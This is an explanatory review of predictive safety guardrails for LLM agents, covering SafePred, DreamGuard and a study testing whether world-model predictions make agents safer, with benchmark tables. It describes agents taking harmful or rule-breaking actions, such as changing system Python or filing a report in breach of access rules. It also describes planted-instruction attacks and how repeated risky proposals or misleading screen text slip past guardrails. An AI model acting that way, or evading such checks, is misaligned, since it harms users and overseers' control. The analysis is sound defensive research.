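Many guardrails are reactive, meaning they check only whether an action looks acceptable at the moment. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an action that such a guardrail would probably allow. An agent can't get a project to run, so it changes the version of Python that the whole computer uses. The project now runs, but system services that relied on the old version break, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the operating system.

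Their guardrail, SafePred, tries to catch such delayed harm:

1. Before the task starts, a language model turns safety documents into a list of policies. The list also includes a general policy against straying from the task.
2. When the agent proposes an action, the world model receives the current screen, the task, the plan, the policies and up to seven recent steps. It describes how the screen will change and, separately, what the action will mean for the rest of the task, such as whether it is irreversible.
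3. The world model lists the policies that the action would violate, and the guardrail converts the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is within a set limit, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation and a suggested alternative, revises its plan and proposes another action.

In one case, the agent was about to type the placeholder "password" at a prompt for administrator access. After a warning from SafePred, it stopped and waited for the user to enter the real one.

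The tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the agent. The researchers used 100 tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark, which take place in office programs, a browser and other software. The danger in these tasks comes from planted instructions or from the agent's own mistakes. WASP has 84 tasks on websites where an attacker has planted instructions. HarmonyGuard is a reactive guardrail that compares each step with written policies and gives feedback.

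| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed policies | Completed task | WASP: followed policies | Completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Policies in the prompt | 92% | 17% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on every measure, but the evidence that it prevents delayed harm is thin. Chen and colleagues picked out 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks. The agent followed the policies on 41 of them without a guardrail, on 41 with HarmonyGuard and on all 44 with SafePred, so the whole improvement comes from three tasks. The general safety prompt also scored 44 out of 44, although the agent then completed only one task. With SafePred it completed about 11, judging by the paper's totals. (The paper's own figure of 35% for these tasks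 appears to repeat the overall rate.)

When the guardrails only labeled single steps on WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. Because this gap is small, much of SafePred's advantage in the full test may come from its feedback and revised plans. SafePred used about 248,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per task, compared with 159,000 for HarmonyGuard and 133,000 with no guardrail.

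### DreamGuard

Running a large language model before every action is slow, so *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller neural network that takes about 25 milliseconds per check. A language model first converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. The smaller network keeps a numerical summary of the run so far and predicts how the action would change it. From the predicted summary, it computes one score for immediate harm and another for risk that has built up over several steps. DreamGuard stops the agent if either the immediate score or a combination of the two is too high.

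The second score is for sequences in which each step looks harmless. For example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to the folder.

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a benchmark of runs like this one. On held-out test runs, it intervened in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps before the first hazardous action, and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe runs. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, with one miss and one false alarm.

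With the same settings on three other benchmarks, DreamGuard caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 10% to 29% of safe ones. On AgentDojo, which tests agents against planted instructions, the reactive guardrail AgentDoG-1.5 caught almost the same share of unsafe runs as DreamGuard, with a third fewer false alarms.

The researchers also tested the guardrails on a live GPT-5.1 agent, using 48 dangerous and 52 harmless cases.

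| Guardrail | Type | Dangerous cases handled safely | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9 of 48 | 49 of 52 |
| SafePred | Predictive | 20 of 48 | 35 of 52 |
| PolicyGuard | Reactive | 24 of 48 | 42 of 52 |
| TS-Guard | Reactive | 32 of 48 | 47 of 52 |
| DreamGuard | Predictive | 35 of 48 | 47 of 52 |

DreamGuard beat the best reactive guardrail by three cases. SafePred did far worse in these tests than in its own paper. On SafetyDrift, it flagged a larger share of safe runs (44%) than of unsafe ones (37%). A competitor ran the tests, on tasks that differ from the ones SafePred was built for, so the results may understate its performance. Still, a guardrail's score on one benchmark seems to be a poor guide to its score on another.

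In one of Lin and colleagues' ablations, prediction helped the DreamGuard guardrail mainly by reducing false alarms. When DreamGuard scored the current summary instead of the predicted one, it caught about the same share of unsafe runs on one benchmark (76%, compared with 77%), but false alarms rose from 10% to 25%.

### Whether adding predictions improves safety

SafePred and DreamGuard combine predictions with feedback, thresholds and the ability to block actions, so their overall scores don't show what the predictions contribute. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask separately whether adding predictions improves safety, whether the predictions are reliable, and whether agents use them.

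They used two simulated environments. In HarnessAudit, agents carry out digital workflows, such as filing a compliance report, under rules about which tools and records they may use and where information may go. In IS-Bench, they do household tasks such as cleaning an electric fan. Four language models acted as agents in three settings:

- **No prediction.** The agent relies on its own judgement.
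- **Advice.** The agent can ask a world model about an action before taking it, and is free to ignore the answer.
- **Constraint.** The guardrail checks proposed actions, blocks those that look too risky and checks each revised version again.

The environments' own permission checks stayed on throughout, and each language model also served as its own world model. For the workflows, the table gives a safety score out of 100 that falls with each broken rule. For the household tasks, it gives the percentage that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

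| Agent | Workflows: no prediction | Advice | Constraint | Household: no prediction | Advice | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

On the workflows, the constraint raised all four agents' safety scores but lowered GLM's task completion score from 85.7 to 77.3 and GPT's from 89.8 to 85.2. The other two agents' completion scores changed little. On the household tasks, Gemini did much better with the constraint and the other three did worse, some only slightly. Agents with the constraint used about 850,000 tokens per task on the workflows, 6.3 times as many as agents without prediction. On the household tasks, they used 3.2 times as many.

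Small differences in the table may be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of safe completion on the household tasks was 5.5 points lower when advice was available, but it never asked for any, so the content of the predictions can't have caused the drop. Qwen's workflow score without predictions also varied between 76.8 and 78.8 across three sets of runs.

The drop in Qwen's score with advice looks more reliable, because it happened with three different world models. When Gemini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the predictions instead of Qwen, advice lowered the score by about five or six points. The constraint still raised the score, but by only three or four points, compared with eight when Qwen made its own predictions.

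Agents asked the world model for advice in only 25% to 47% of workflow runs. After asking, they changed their next action about nine times out of ten, but Zhao and colleagues' measure of corrections from unsafe to safe never exceeded 20%. Sometimes the advice was falsely reassuring. In one run, an agent paused before an irreversible compliance filing to ask for a prediction. The world model predicted no violations, the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

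### Why accurate predictions can miss most of the danger

To measure reliability, the researchers asked seven language models whether the current action in a recorded run, or a particular later action, would break a safety rule. The questions covered up to six actions on the workflows and three on the household tasks, counting the current one. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, and recall is the share of risky actions that the model flags.

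When most actions are harmless, these can be very different. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 actions are risky:

| Predictor | Risky actions caught | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "safe" | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| Rarely gives a warning | 10 | 40 | 10 | 95% | 20% |
| Often gives a warning | 40 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 80% |

The second predictor correctly classifies 940 harmless actions and 10 risky ones, or 950 out of 1,000, the same number as a predictor that never gives a warning. The third has the lowest accuracy but identifies the most risky actions.

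Zhao and colleagues found that several models missed many more risky actions when they had to look beyond the current one, although their accuracy held fairly steady. On the workflows, Qwen3.5-27B had lower recall at every later step than for the current action. At the sixth step, predicting the run one action at a time gave higher accuracy but lower recall than judging the sixth action directly.

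Recall didn't always decline. It recovered at later steps in some household tests, and on the workflows it stayed comparatively stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, when that model judged later actions directly. Giving a model the full safety rules for the task could also improve recall. Even so, the predictions are often worst at finding delayed harm, which is the kind of harm that justifies a predictive guardrail.

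### Whether agents act on what they are told

To answer the third question, the researchers tampered with the predictions in the constraint setting. With Qwen as the agent, they replaced each explanation with irrelevant text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. The safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while the task completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains need not come from faithful use of the predictions.

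I think this is right about the explanations but not about the predictions as a whole. The irrelevant text replaced the explanation, the advice and the numerical score, but the guardrail kept its verdict of risky or not risky and could still block actions. The agent seems to have become safer because the guardrail blocked some of its actions, with or without a relevant explanation. With Gemini as the agent, irrelevant text lowered both safety and task completion, so that agent may have been using the explanations.

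The researchers then also reversed the verdicts, so that the guardrail favoured risky actions and obstructed harmless ones. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, and its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without the completion score.

In another test, the guardrail ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the actual result. This is close to having a perfect world model for one step. Gemini's safety score rose to 82.4, ten points above its score with ordinary predictions. Qwen's and GLM's scores hardly changed. Knowing exactly what the next action does apparently isn't enough if the harm depends on later actions.

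A household example shows how a guardrail can predict a danger and still allow it. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't support switching it off, so the agent again proposed pouring. The world model's output identified the strip as still live, described the hazard as manageable with careful pouring, and rated the risk at 0.45. This was below the limit of 0.7, so the guardrail let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

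This design is generally weak against repeated proposals. Suppose a guardrail catches 80% of risky actions, and an agent proposes five risky versions of the same step. If the guardrail's errors are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%.

### What a guarantee would require

None of these results is a safety guarantee. They are rates measured on particular benchmarks, and a different agent or task could change them.

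DreamGuard comes closest to a guarantee because it sets its thresholds by conformal calibration, a statistical method with a mathematical proof. The method takes the highest risk score from each of a group of safe runs and chooses a threshold that only a chosen share of new safe runs should exceed. This limits false alarms but not missed dangers. Applying the same method to unsafe runs could limit missed dangers, but with 100 such runs for calibration, the lowest miss rate it could certify would be 1 in 101. The proof also holds only if new runs come from the same source as the calibration runs. When DreamGuard moved from SafetyDrift to AgentDojo with its thresholds unchanged, its false alarm rate rose from 3.7% to 29.4%.

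Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew on 163 works about world models, attacks, defences and evaluation in *Towards Safe World Models*, and concluded that accurate prediction alone doesn't establish safety. Error bars that are right on average may be wrong for rare hazards. In one experiment they describe, researchers altered a learned model of a pole-balancing cart so that its controller performed much worse, even though the model fitted its test data as well as before. Planning makes such errors matter more, because a search for the best-looking action tends to find actions whose danger the model underestimates. They also recommend that layers of protection use partly independent evidence. A language model that checks its own proposals provides little independence, and text planted on a screen could mislead both the agent and a guardrail that reads the same screen.

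A guarantee for a language-model agent would need a definition of harm that covers everything people want to prevent. It would also need a proven limit on the chance that the guardrail lets a harmful action through, and that limit would have to hold for the actions the agent proposes in the new environment. The guardrail would have to check every action, and the agent would need something safe to do if the guardrail blocked them all.

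The permitted error is small because the risks of single actions add up over a long run. Testing alone would take about 300,000 independent trials, under the same conditions as real use and without any failures, to show with 95% confidence that each action has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of causing harm. The benchmarks in this section have dozens or hundreds of tasks.

Fixed rules can sometimes give firmer protection with much less computation. If the operating system makes a folder read-only and the agent can't change that setting, the agent can't delete the files in it, whatever a world model predicts. Wang and colleagues note that the protection depends on how complete the rules are. Someone has to know in advance which folders matter, and a rule about folders doesn't stop the agent from sending an email it shouldn't.
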